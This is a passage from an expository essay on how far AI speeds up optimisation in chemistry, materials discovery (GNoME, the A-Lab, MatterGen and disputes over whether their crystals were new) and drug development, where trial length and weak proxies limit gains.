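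The search also depends on which options it includes. *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization* (2021) reports that the most critical part of optimising a Suzuki coupling was defining a broad and unbiased set of options. If Shields and colleagues had left out the ligand CgMe-PPh, no optimiser could have reached the top yields. They also tested whether models trained on all 1,728 results could predict the yields for two new ligands. The best model did well on one, but every model did poorly on the other, mostly by predicting yields that were too high.

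Language models have an advantage here because they can suggest options that nobody listed. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional reagents, several of which appear in the best mixtures. But someone still has to obtain the reagents, and most of the enzymes it proposed were not for sale.

### Failures that nobody published

Angello and colleagues had tried to train a model to predict good conditions for Suzuki coupling from the many thousands of reactions in the literature, without new experiments, but failed. They mainly blame the lack of published reports of failed reactions, and the weak link between chemists' choices of conditions and the structures of their starting materials.

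A model trained only on successful reactions can recommend the wrong catalyst. Suppose catalyst A yields 80% with half of all starting materials and nothing with the rest, while catalyst B yields 60% with all of them. If chemists publish only the reactions that work, the published yields will average 80% for A and 60% for B. A model trained on them would recommend A, although the true averages are 40% for A and 60% for B. More computation cannot correct this, because the data contain no record of the failures. The robot in the Suzuki study recorded low yields as well as high ones, which is one reason its smaller dataset was more useful.

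### From small wells to large reactors

Conditions that work in a tiny test may not work in production. In the Ginkgo study, the mixture that cost $422 a gram produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a small tube but only 0.29 at the same volume in the plates that the robots used for most of the search. The liquid in the tube probably gets more oxygen because it has about five times as much surface for its volume.

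The ranking also changed between the plates and the tubes. Of the six best mixtures, the one that produced the most protein in the plates came fifth in the tubes, and the cheapest in the tubes came last in the plates. The plates were therefore an imperfect proxy for the tubes, and a search using only the plates would have picked a different mixture. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that some of the improvements may depend on oxygen supply and the shape of the container.

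Larger equipment also changes how heat escapes. A reactor ten times as wide and tall holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much surface. If the reaction gives off heat at the same rate per litre, each square metre of wall has to remove ten times as much heat. Chemists may have to add the ingredients more slowly or dilute them, and measure the yield again at the new scale. Each experiment at that scale uses far more material.

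## New materials predicted by computation

Materials scientists often look for crystals that nobody has made, in the hope of better batteries or magnets. Making and testing every possible crystal would take far too long, so they first calculate which ones should be stable. AI systems have become very good at finding crystals that are stable according to these calculations, but several of the crystals that researchers then made turned out to be known compounds or close relatives of them.

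### Distance from the convex hull

At low temperature, a crystal is stable if rearranging its atoms into other crystals would not lower their energy. Its score is therefore the difference between its energy and that of the lowest-energy mixture of other crystals the same atoms could form.

In a hypothetical system of two elements, A and B, each pure element has a reference energy of zero, and the only known compound, AB, has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The alternative to a candidate compound, A₃B, is a mixture of pure A and AB. Half the mixture's atoms are in each, so its average energy is −0.20 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.15 eV per atom, it tends to break down into the mixture. If its energy is −0.25, it is stable.

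On a graph of energy against composition, mixtures lie on straight lines between compounds. The lowest possible chain of such lines is the *convex hull*, and the score of a candidate with composition *x* is its distance from it:

$$\Delta E = E(x) - E_{\text{hull}}(x)$$

Each new stable compound changes the hull. Suppose a search also finds A₂B at −0.28. This is below the old hull, which is at −0.267 for that composition, so A₂B looks stable. But with A₃B on the hull at −0.25, a mixture of A₃B and AB reaches −0.30 at the same composition, which puts A₂B 0.02 above the hull. A crystal can therefore look stable only because no one has yet considered a competing compound.

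Researchers usually calculate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method that is too slow to run on every candidate.

### GNoME

Google DeepMind's GNoME, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), uses a neural network to choose which crystals to check with DFT. The network was first trained on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. The system then generated candidates, mainly by swapping elements in known crystals, and the network predicted their energies. Researchers checked the most promising candidates with DFT and used the results as training data for the next round, much as engineers retrain a surrogate model on new simulations.

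The process generated over a billion candidates. Over six rounds, the share of checked structures that were stable according to DFT calculations rose from under 6% to over 80%. For a second version of the network, which took only chemical formulas as input, the share rose from under 3% to 33%. In earlier work it was about 1%.

The search found 2.2 million structures below the old hull. Only 381,000 of them are on the new hull, because other new structures displaced most of them, as A₃B displaced A₂B. Researchers previously knew of about 48,000 crystals that were stable by the same calculation. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that future discoveries could displace some of the 381,000.

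Experimenters working independently had made 736 of the predicted structures, so some of the predictions are certainly real. That is about 0.2% of 381,000, but nobody had tried to make most of the others, so the percentage is little help in estimating how many would fail. The team also recalculated some energies with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the new crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable.

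### What the energy leaves out

DFT can be wrong about the stability of a compound that chemists make routinely. It places lanthanum manganese oxide, LaMnO₃, 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, although many papers report its synthesis. When a compound's calculated energy is too high, competing compounds also seem more stable than they are.

Temperature is a more general problem. The standard calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, with every atom in a fixed place. In a real crystal, two elements often share the same set of sites at random, which chemists call disorder. Heat favours disorder, because what counts at temperature *T* is the free energy *E* − *TS*, where *S* is the entropy. If a fraction *x* of the shared sites holds one element and the rest hold another, random mixing adds an entropy per site of

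$$S = -k\left[x \ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\right]$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Take Mg₃NiO₄, in which nickel fills a quarter of the metal sites. At 1,000°C, *TS* is about 0.062 eV per metal atom, or 0.031 eV per atom when the oxygen is included. Unless putting the metals in order lowers the energy by more than that, the disordered crystal is the stable one. The effect is nearly three times GNoME's average prediction error of 0.011 eV. Order may win again as the crystal cools, but by then the atoms often move too slowly to rearrange.

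About half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of measured crystals, are disordered in some way. The share may be higher among predicted crystals. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found that 39,067 of 45,195 GNoME structures contain two metals with atoms of similar size, which could easily swap places. *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting likely disorder. The method flagged over 80% of the predicted materials in one dataset, according to the Fritz Haber Institute's *New International Study Uncovers Major Limitations in AI-Driven Materials Discovery*.

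Disorder also makes it hard to count discoveries. A known disordered crystal has many possible ordered versions, and a computer that compares structures atom by atom will classify each one as new. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) calls these versions the "ordered children" of "disordered parents" and warns that they systematically inflate discovery rates.

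Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, objected in April 2024 that many GNoME entries rely on an ordering of metal ions that is unlikely in the real world, The Stack reports. They examined a random sample of the structures and found none that was credible, novel and useful, according to 404 Media. They had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds" but expected the list to contain some. DeepMind told The Register that it stood by all the claims in its paper, Silicon Republic reports.

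The criticism about usefulness is partly about terminology, since Cheetham and Seshadri want to reserve "material" for compounds that have shown some use. But GNoME's search optimised stability rather than usefulness, which matters for the claim that anything measurable can be optimised, because people want crystals they can use. For example, Merchant and colleagues applied further filters to the calculated structures and identified 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, but somebody still has to make them and measure how well they conduct.

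### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, was meant to speed up the synthesis of predicted materials. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's data.

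For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays at its own set of angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. Software compared the measured pattern with the expected one and estimated how much of the sample was the target. If the estimate was below 50%, another program chose a new recipe.

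That program was designed to avoid intermediate compounds that leave too little energy to drive the last step. One iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had a low yield when made by a route whose last step released only 0.008 eV per atom. A route through a different intermediate left 0.077 eV per atom for the last step and raised the yield by about 70%. The target's distance from the hull is the same for both routes, so it cannot be used to predict which recipe will work.

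#### Were the compounds new?

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, rechecked the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials. They counted 36 claimed successes, leaving out seven samples that were less than half target, and found at least one of these problems in 35 of them:

- In 24, the predicted crystal was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and nothing showed that the sample was ordered.
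- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements very badly.
- In 8, the team had compared the measurements with a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 3, the compound was already in the crystal database.

The A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄, for example, was almost certainly the ordinary mixed oxide of magnesium and nickel. If its magnesium and nickel were ordered, its X-ray diffraction pattern would have an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and it has none. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the spacing of the atoms changes steadily with the mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's sample it was 4.203, which corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe.

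X-rays cannot always show whether the elements in a crystal are ordered or mixed. They scatter from electrons, and tin has 50 electrons while antimony has 51, so the two arrangements of these elements look almost the same. Five of the claimed compounds were lead–antimony oxides, and X-rays would have had great difficulty detecting the ordering in three of them. Leeman and colleagues point out that all five are related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

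They acknowledge that their own fits are not definitive, because they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs. But a separate computer search, *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, found a close geometric match in the crystal database for all 43 samples, including the partial successes. Most of these matches differ from the sample in at least one element, so they show that the structures were familiar, but not that every compound was already known.

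By January 2026, *Nature* had published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, and reclassified four as inconclusive. This reduces the number of successes from 41 to 36, out of 57 targets. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

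The correction withdraws the claim of novelty, which had made the original paper remarkable. It still claims that the robot usually made its targets, but the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. By that standard even Mg₃NiO₄ counts, although people had to regrind the sample and heat it again. A robot that makes 36 of 57 unfamiliar targets without being given their recipes is still useful to chemists.

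The results are also a small test of the hull as a proxy. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear correlation between a target's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab made it. But all the targets were on the hull or within 0.01 eV of it. Like AlphaChip's proxy cost, calculated stability may still separate bad candidates from good ones, even if it cannot rank the good ones. Of the 17 targets the A-Lab failed to make, 11 had reaction steps that were too slow, and only three failures seemed to come from errors in the calculated energies.

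### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

GNoME filters candidates for stability, while Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals intended to be stable and have a chosen property. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and repeatedly adjusts the elements, their positions and the shape of the repeating unit, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues report in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025) that 75% of a sample of its crystals were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, though only 3% were below it.

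MatterGen is good at optimising calculated properties. In one test, the goal was to find new crystals with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) above 400 gigapascals, using at most 180 DFT calculations. MatterGen found 106, although its training data for this property contained only two such crystals. Screening existing candidates found 40.

Methods simpler than generative models remain competitive at finding stable crystals. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025) compared four generative models with a method that swaps ions in known compounds. Ion swapping produced more new stable crystals, although many closely resembled known ones. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks.

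To test MatterGen in the laboratory, Zeni and colleagues generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values of the bulk modulus. Filters reduced these 32,768 to 75, and experts picked four. The team managed to make one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium (TaCr₂O₆) with a target of 200 gigapascals. The sample was disordered, unlike the predicted structure. Four measurements gave 158 ± 11 gigapascals, and the team used the highest, 169, to claim a result within 20% of the target.

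They used the highest value because the powder sample probably contained gaps, which would make it seem softer. But if ±11 is the standard deviation of the measurements, random variation alone would put the highest of four at about 169. The average misses the target by 21%.

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that the compound was not new either. Chemists had reported a disordered oxide with the same structure and equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971. That oxide was in the data MatterGen used to check for novelty, and the training data included three ordered versions of it. Zeni and colleagues had anticipated this problem and built a program to match ordered crystals with disordered ones, but it missed this case.

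Juelsholt also reanalysed the X-ray data. The original fit assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimated composition. A fit with realistic vibrations puts tantalum on 43% of the metal sites. The target was 33% and the 1971 compound has 50%, so the sample was closer to the known compound than the prediction was. Juelsholt cautions that the composition could still be slightly wrong, because the published data do not describe the instrument.

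Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, so it was new only if one more point in a known series of mixtures counts as a discovery. Juelsholt thinks it would count if the new proportions gave a better material, but the known compound has a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, higher than any of the four measurements. He published without contacting Zeni and colleagues, but *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, cites his analysis as evidence that disorder is still difficult for generative models.

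This one compound doesn't show that MatterGen mostly repeats its training data. Juelsholt found no other published MatterGen prediction that was already known, apart from some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had identified as probable disordered crystals. MatterGen also generated over 2,000 crystals that experimenters had made but that were missing from its training data, which is good evidence that it can generate crystals that people can make.

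### From candidates to samples

If a neural network takes a hundredth of a second to score a crystal, one processor can score 8.6 million a day. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, and attempted a little over three targets a day. At that rate, it would take about 310 years to try GNoME's 381,000 crystals. *From prediction to realization* reports that AI has identified millions of crystals that should be stable, but people had made only several hundred of them by the time the paper was published.

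The A-Lab works in open air, so it can make only those of the 381,000 predicted materials that are stable in air. If its methods suited all of them, a hundred such laboratories could try them in about three years. Only 30% of the A-Lab's recipes produced their targets, and many samples contained large amounts of other compounds. Other automated methods can make up to 10,000 samples a day, but each works only for certain kinds of material.

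Checking what a sample contains can take longer than making it. The A-Lab's experiments took 17 days, but establishing what they had produced took about two years. Leeman and colleagues say that anyone who claims a new material has to rule out every known compound that could plausibly have formed, including leftover ingredients, and measure which elements are present, which is difficult unless the sample is nearly pure. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, conclude that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight because data are scarce and synthesis is complex.

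The most important measurement, whether the new material is better than what people already use, comes last. Neither the GNoME paper nor the A-Lab paper reports measuring a new crystal that outperforms an existing one, and MatterGen's sample was easier to compress than a related known material.

Automated laboratories can optimise such a score directly when they work with a familiar kind of material. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes one that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices per working day, initially organic solar cells. A later system from the same group varied ten settings for preparing perovskite solar cells and reached efficiencies above 23%. It improved the preparation process by measuring how well each cell worked, without needing to predict a new crystal.

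## Drug discovery and measurements that take years

An automated laboratory can measure a solar cell's efficiency on the day it makes the cell. Finding out whether a drug helps patients can take years, so drug companies first judge candidates by quicker measurements:

1. *Binding.* Does the molecule attach to its target, usually a protein involved in the disease? A computer can estimate this in minutes, and a laboratory can test it in days.
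2. *Cells.* Does it have the intended effect on living cells? Growing and treating them takes days or weeks.
3. *Animals.* Does it work in an animal with a similar disease, without doing too much harm? This often takes months.
4. *Patients.* Does it make people better? Small phase I trials mainly test safety, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and large phase III trials provide the evidence that regulators require.

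Each measurement is slower and more expensive than the last but closer to what matters, and each of the first three is a proxy for the one after it. Even together, these proxies are weak. Regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates, a rate that has changed little in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

Much of AI's progress in drug discovery has been in binding, including predicting how drugs fit into proteins. Shaywitz (2026) points out in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A drug also has to reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, avoid acting on other proteins and be safe enough to take. Some molecules pass a binding test by interfering with the test, which is the chemical equivalent of an evaluator exploit.

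### Better proxies or bigger searches

Suppose that scores at each stage have a correlation of 0.7 with scores at the next, and that binding affects patients only through the stages in between. The correlation between binding and benefit to patients is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If a company picks the best binder out of *N* molecules, its expected benefit, in standard deviations above the average molecule, is

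$$\rho_1\,\rho_2\,\rho_3\,m_N$$

where the ρs are the three correlations and *m_N* is how far the best of *N* random draws lies above the average. As with repeated sampling from a language model, that is about 3.2 for 1,000 draws and 4.9 for a million, so the benefit is 1.1 or 1.7. But raising each correlation from 0.7 to 0.8 also gives 1.7, with only 1,000 molecules. The formula probably flatters the larger search, because it assumes that the correlations hold even among the very best binders.

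Jack Scannell, who studies productivity in drug research, uses the term *predictive validity* for how well a measurement predicts the outcome that matters. Shaywitz reports that Scannell thinks giving AI data from poor biological models only produces wrong answers faster.

### Success rates in trials

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) looked through the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises their results. The table compares these results with industry averages from various sources. The intervals are calculated from the counts.

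| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 69% to 96% | 40% to 65% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17% to 69% | 29% to 40% |

The phase I result is hard to attribute to chance, but ten drugs are too few to show whether AI makes any difference in phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for the drop in success between the phases. Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs and clears it. Success in phase II depends on whether acting on the target helps against the disease, so even a well-made molecule will fail if it has the wrong target.

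AI may also deserve less credit for phase I results than the table suggests. Jayatunga and colleagues counted vaccines, compounds for targets that AI had suggested, and existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. An existing drug may already have passed safety tests in people. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also cites an objection from Andreas Bender and others that most AI projects work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

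Some investors are more confident. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a forecast by the data company PitchBook that a drug's overall chance of success may rise from about 8% to 18%. These figures imply that roughly half of the drugs that pass phase II go on to succeed. If the true phase II success rate for AI-discovered drugs is between 17% and 69%, the same calculation gives an overall chance of between 8% and 31%.

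Newer figures in PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* put the phase II success rate at 45% for AI-based companies and 29% for the industry, again from limited data. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 67 completed phase II programmes.

### Rentosertib

The best-known test of an AI-designed drug is a trial of Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, which is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Patients live an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. AI suggested both the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* reports that Insilico tested only 78 molecules in 18 months. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, estimates that getting a drug ready for trials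 usually takes 4.5 years.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) published the phase IIa results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The main sign of benefit was in forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a full breath. According to BiopharmaTrend, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

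That is a promising result for a disease that existing drugs can only slow down. But each group had only about 18 patients, and comparing two groups that small can reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation or more. Tong's *AI drug startup touts promising advance in treating lung disease* adds that some other measurements were inconclusive and that several patients on the drug developed liver injury. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar overall rates of side effects in every group, including placebo. Lung capacity at 12 weeks is also a proxy for how long and how well patients will live, which is what they most want to know.

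The first patient in the phase III trial received treatment on 9 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor's blog. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients. Zhavoronkov estimates that AI saved three years of design work, but he expects no such saving in the trials, which he told Tong move at the same speed for everybody.

### Phase III results, approvals and failures

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, is closer to approval in the United States. Takeda says about 70% of patients in two phase III trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In June 2026 it also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug that acts on the same protein. According to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, over 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, more than 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. The US Food and Drug Administration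 (FDA) aims to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027.

Whether AI designed zasocitinib depends on what counts as AI design. IntuitionLabs traces the drug to physics-based calculations of binding strength that began around 2016, for a target that others had already validated. Either way, the trial is good evidence that designing a better molecule can produce a better treatment when the target is right.

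The FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. In September, China conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that Mprosevir's developers first screened 49 billion compounds with a laboratory method that tags each one with DNA. AI then cut about a hundred promising candidates to nine, six of which did well in tests. AI also helped refine the chosen molecule, so "AI-assisted" is a fair description, but the laboratory screen eliminated most of the compounds.

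Other AI drugs have failed. Recursion's treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working (Fortune, 2025). Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early-stage trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect (*AI in Drug Discovery*). Most drugs fail in trials, so these failures do not show that AI's candidates are worse than others. But Exscientia's case shows why a better molecule may not help, since the competitor's result cast doubt on the target, not just on one drug.

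### Why computation cannot shorten some trials

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo. Let *d* be the difference between the average results of the two groups, divided by the standard deviation among patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

patients. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes 175 patients per group, or 350 in all. An effect twice as large takes only 44 per group, so a much better drug would need a much smaller trial.

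Recruiting more patients can also shorten a trial, but the number needed rises steeply as the trial gets shorter. Suppose patients with a lung disease lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year on average, a drug halves that loss, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 250 millilitres. After a year the groups differ by 100 millilitres, so the trial needs about 98 patients per group. A 12-week trial would need about 1,840 per group, because the difference by then is only 23 millilitres. Even a very large trial can't detect a benefit or side effect that takes longer than the trial to appear.

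How long drug development takes therefore depends in large part on how quickly the disease changes. Mprosevir's developers took only three and a half years from finding the candidate to finishing its trials, partly because a mild COVID infection usually clears up within weeks. Psoriasis trials can measure changes in the skin after 16 weeks. Brain diseases often take years to get noticeably worse, and Shaywitz notes that no amount of computing can speed them up.

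For cancer drugs, the three phases of clinical trials take an average of 10.8 years, according to figures in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Amdahl's law applies here too. If design takes 4.5 years before the trials, cutting it to 18 months shortens the total by 20%, and making it instantaneous shortens the total by 29%. A search that learned only from completed phase III trials, one after another, would get about nine results in a century.

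### Amodei's limiting factors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), accepts that such limits exist. He asks how much being smarter helps with a task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, and lists five things that can hold it back:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
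- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- *Human constraints.* These include laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He mainly argues that intelligence can get around many of these limits, given time. AI might invent a test in cells that replaces one in animals, build instruments that collect the missing data, or improve the science enough to make human trials cheaper or less necessary. He thinks of AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments as well as analysing data.

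Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives over half of all progress in biology. He believes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some could also have come sooner. Scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. He expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

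CRISPR also supports the opposing view, because the first treatment based on it won approval in 2023, 11 years after researchers showed how to use it as an editing tool. Faster discovery would have started development sooner but not necessarily shortened it. Recognising in hindsight that a discovery could have been made earlier is also easier than finding it among ideas that lead nowhere.

### The critics, and the evidence from 2026

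Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, expects AI to transform medicine eventually but thinks biologists have not yet measured enough of human biology for AI to find cures in the data. In Shaywitz's account, she compares current AI to a maker of excellent keys, often for the wrong locks. Companies already concentrate on familiar targets, and just 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the 2024 pipeline.

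In a 2026 review, Shaywitz, Bender, Scannell and colleagues call the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They calculate that improving success rates around phase II would help most, while much AI work concentrates on finding molecules, where data are plentiful. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) quote the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who doubts that AI will help much with the hardest parts of running large trials, such as negotiating with hundreds of sites and enrolling patients. BioSpace reports in *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* that Isomorphic Labs, whose model predicts how drugs bind, has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial.

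This record is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, which covers the 5 to 10 years after AI starts to outperform Nobel laureates in most fields. The drugs now finishing trials came from much older systems. But the record supports the critics' claim that better molecules alone have not solved the problem.

Some work from 2026 looks more like what Amodei had in mind. A Stanford team used AI agents to catalogue about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*. The team found that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if their target was concentrated in particular cell types and its gene behaved like an on-off switch. If choosing such targets raised the usual 12% approval rate by 48%, the rate would be about 18%. That would be a large gain for the industry, but the pattern comes from past trials and may not hold for new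 targets.

Other companies simulate trials. KSL reports that BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials before the results were known, and that five of the first six were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time, so it is too early to say how good the simulations are. The one wrong forecast was for pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. In September 2026 Novartis said the drug had not reduced heart attacks or strokes.

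Pelacarsen shows the difficulty with Amodei's hope for quicker measurements. A biomarker, such as the level of a substance in the blood, can shorten a trial only if changing it reliably predicts what happens to patients. LDL cholesterol meets this condition. The FDA approved Lerochol in December 2025 based on trials that measured LDL after 24 or 52 weeks, according to the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots*. Researchers could trust LDL because earlier trials had followed patients for years and counted heart attacks. AI may suggest new biomarkers quickly, but checking them requires the same kind of long-term patient data.

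Measuring an accepted outcome more precisely is easier. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that the FDA has qualified an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials. If more consistent scoring reduced the standard deviation among patients by 20%, a trial would need 36% fewer patients but would have to follow them for just as long.

Perhaps nobody has enough reason to pay for validating a new biomarker. A company can patent a molecule, but if it validates a better way to measure a disease, its competitors benefit too. Shaywitz therefore suggests that public funders, disease foundations and groups of companies share the cost.
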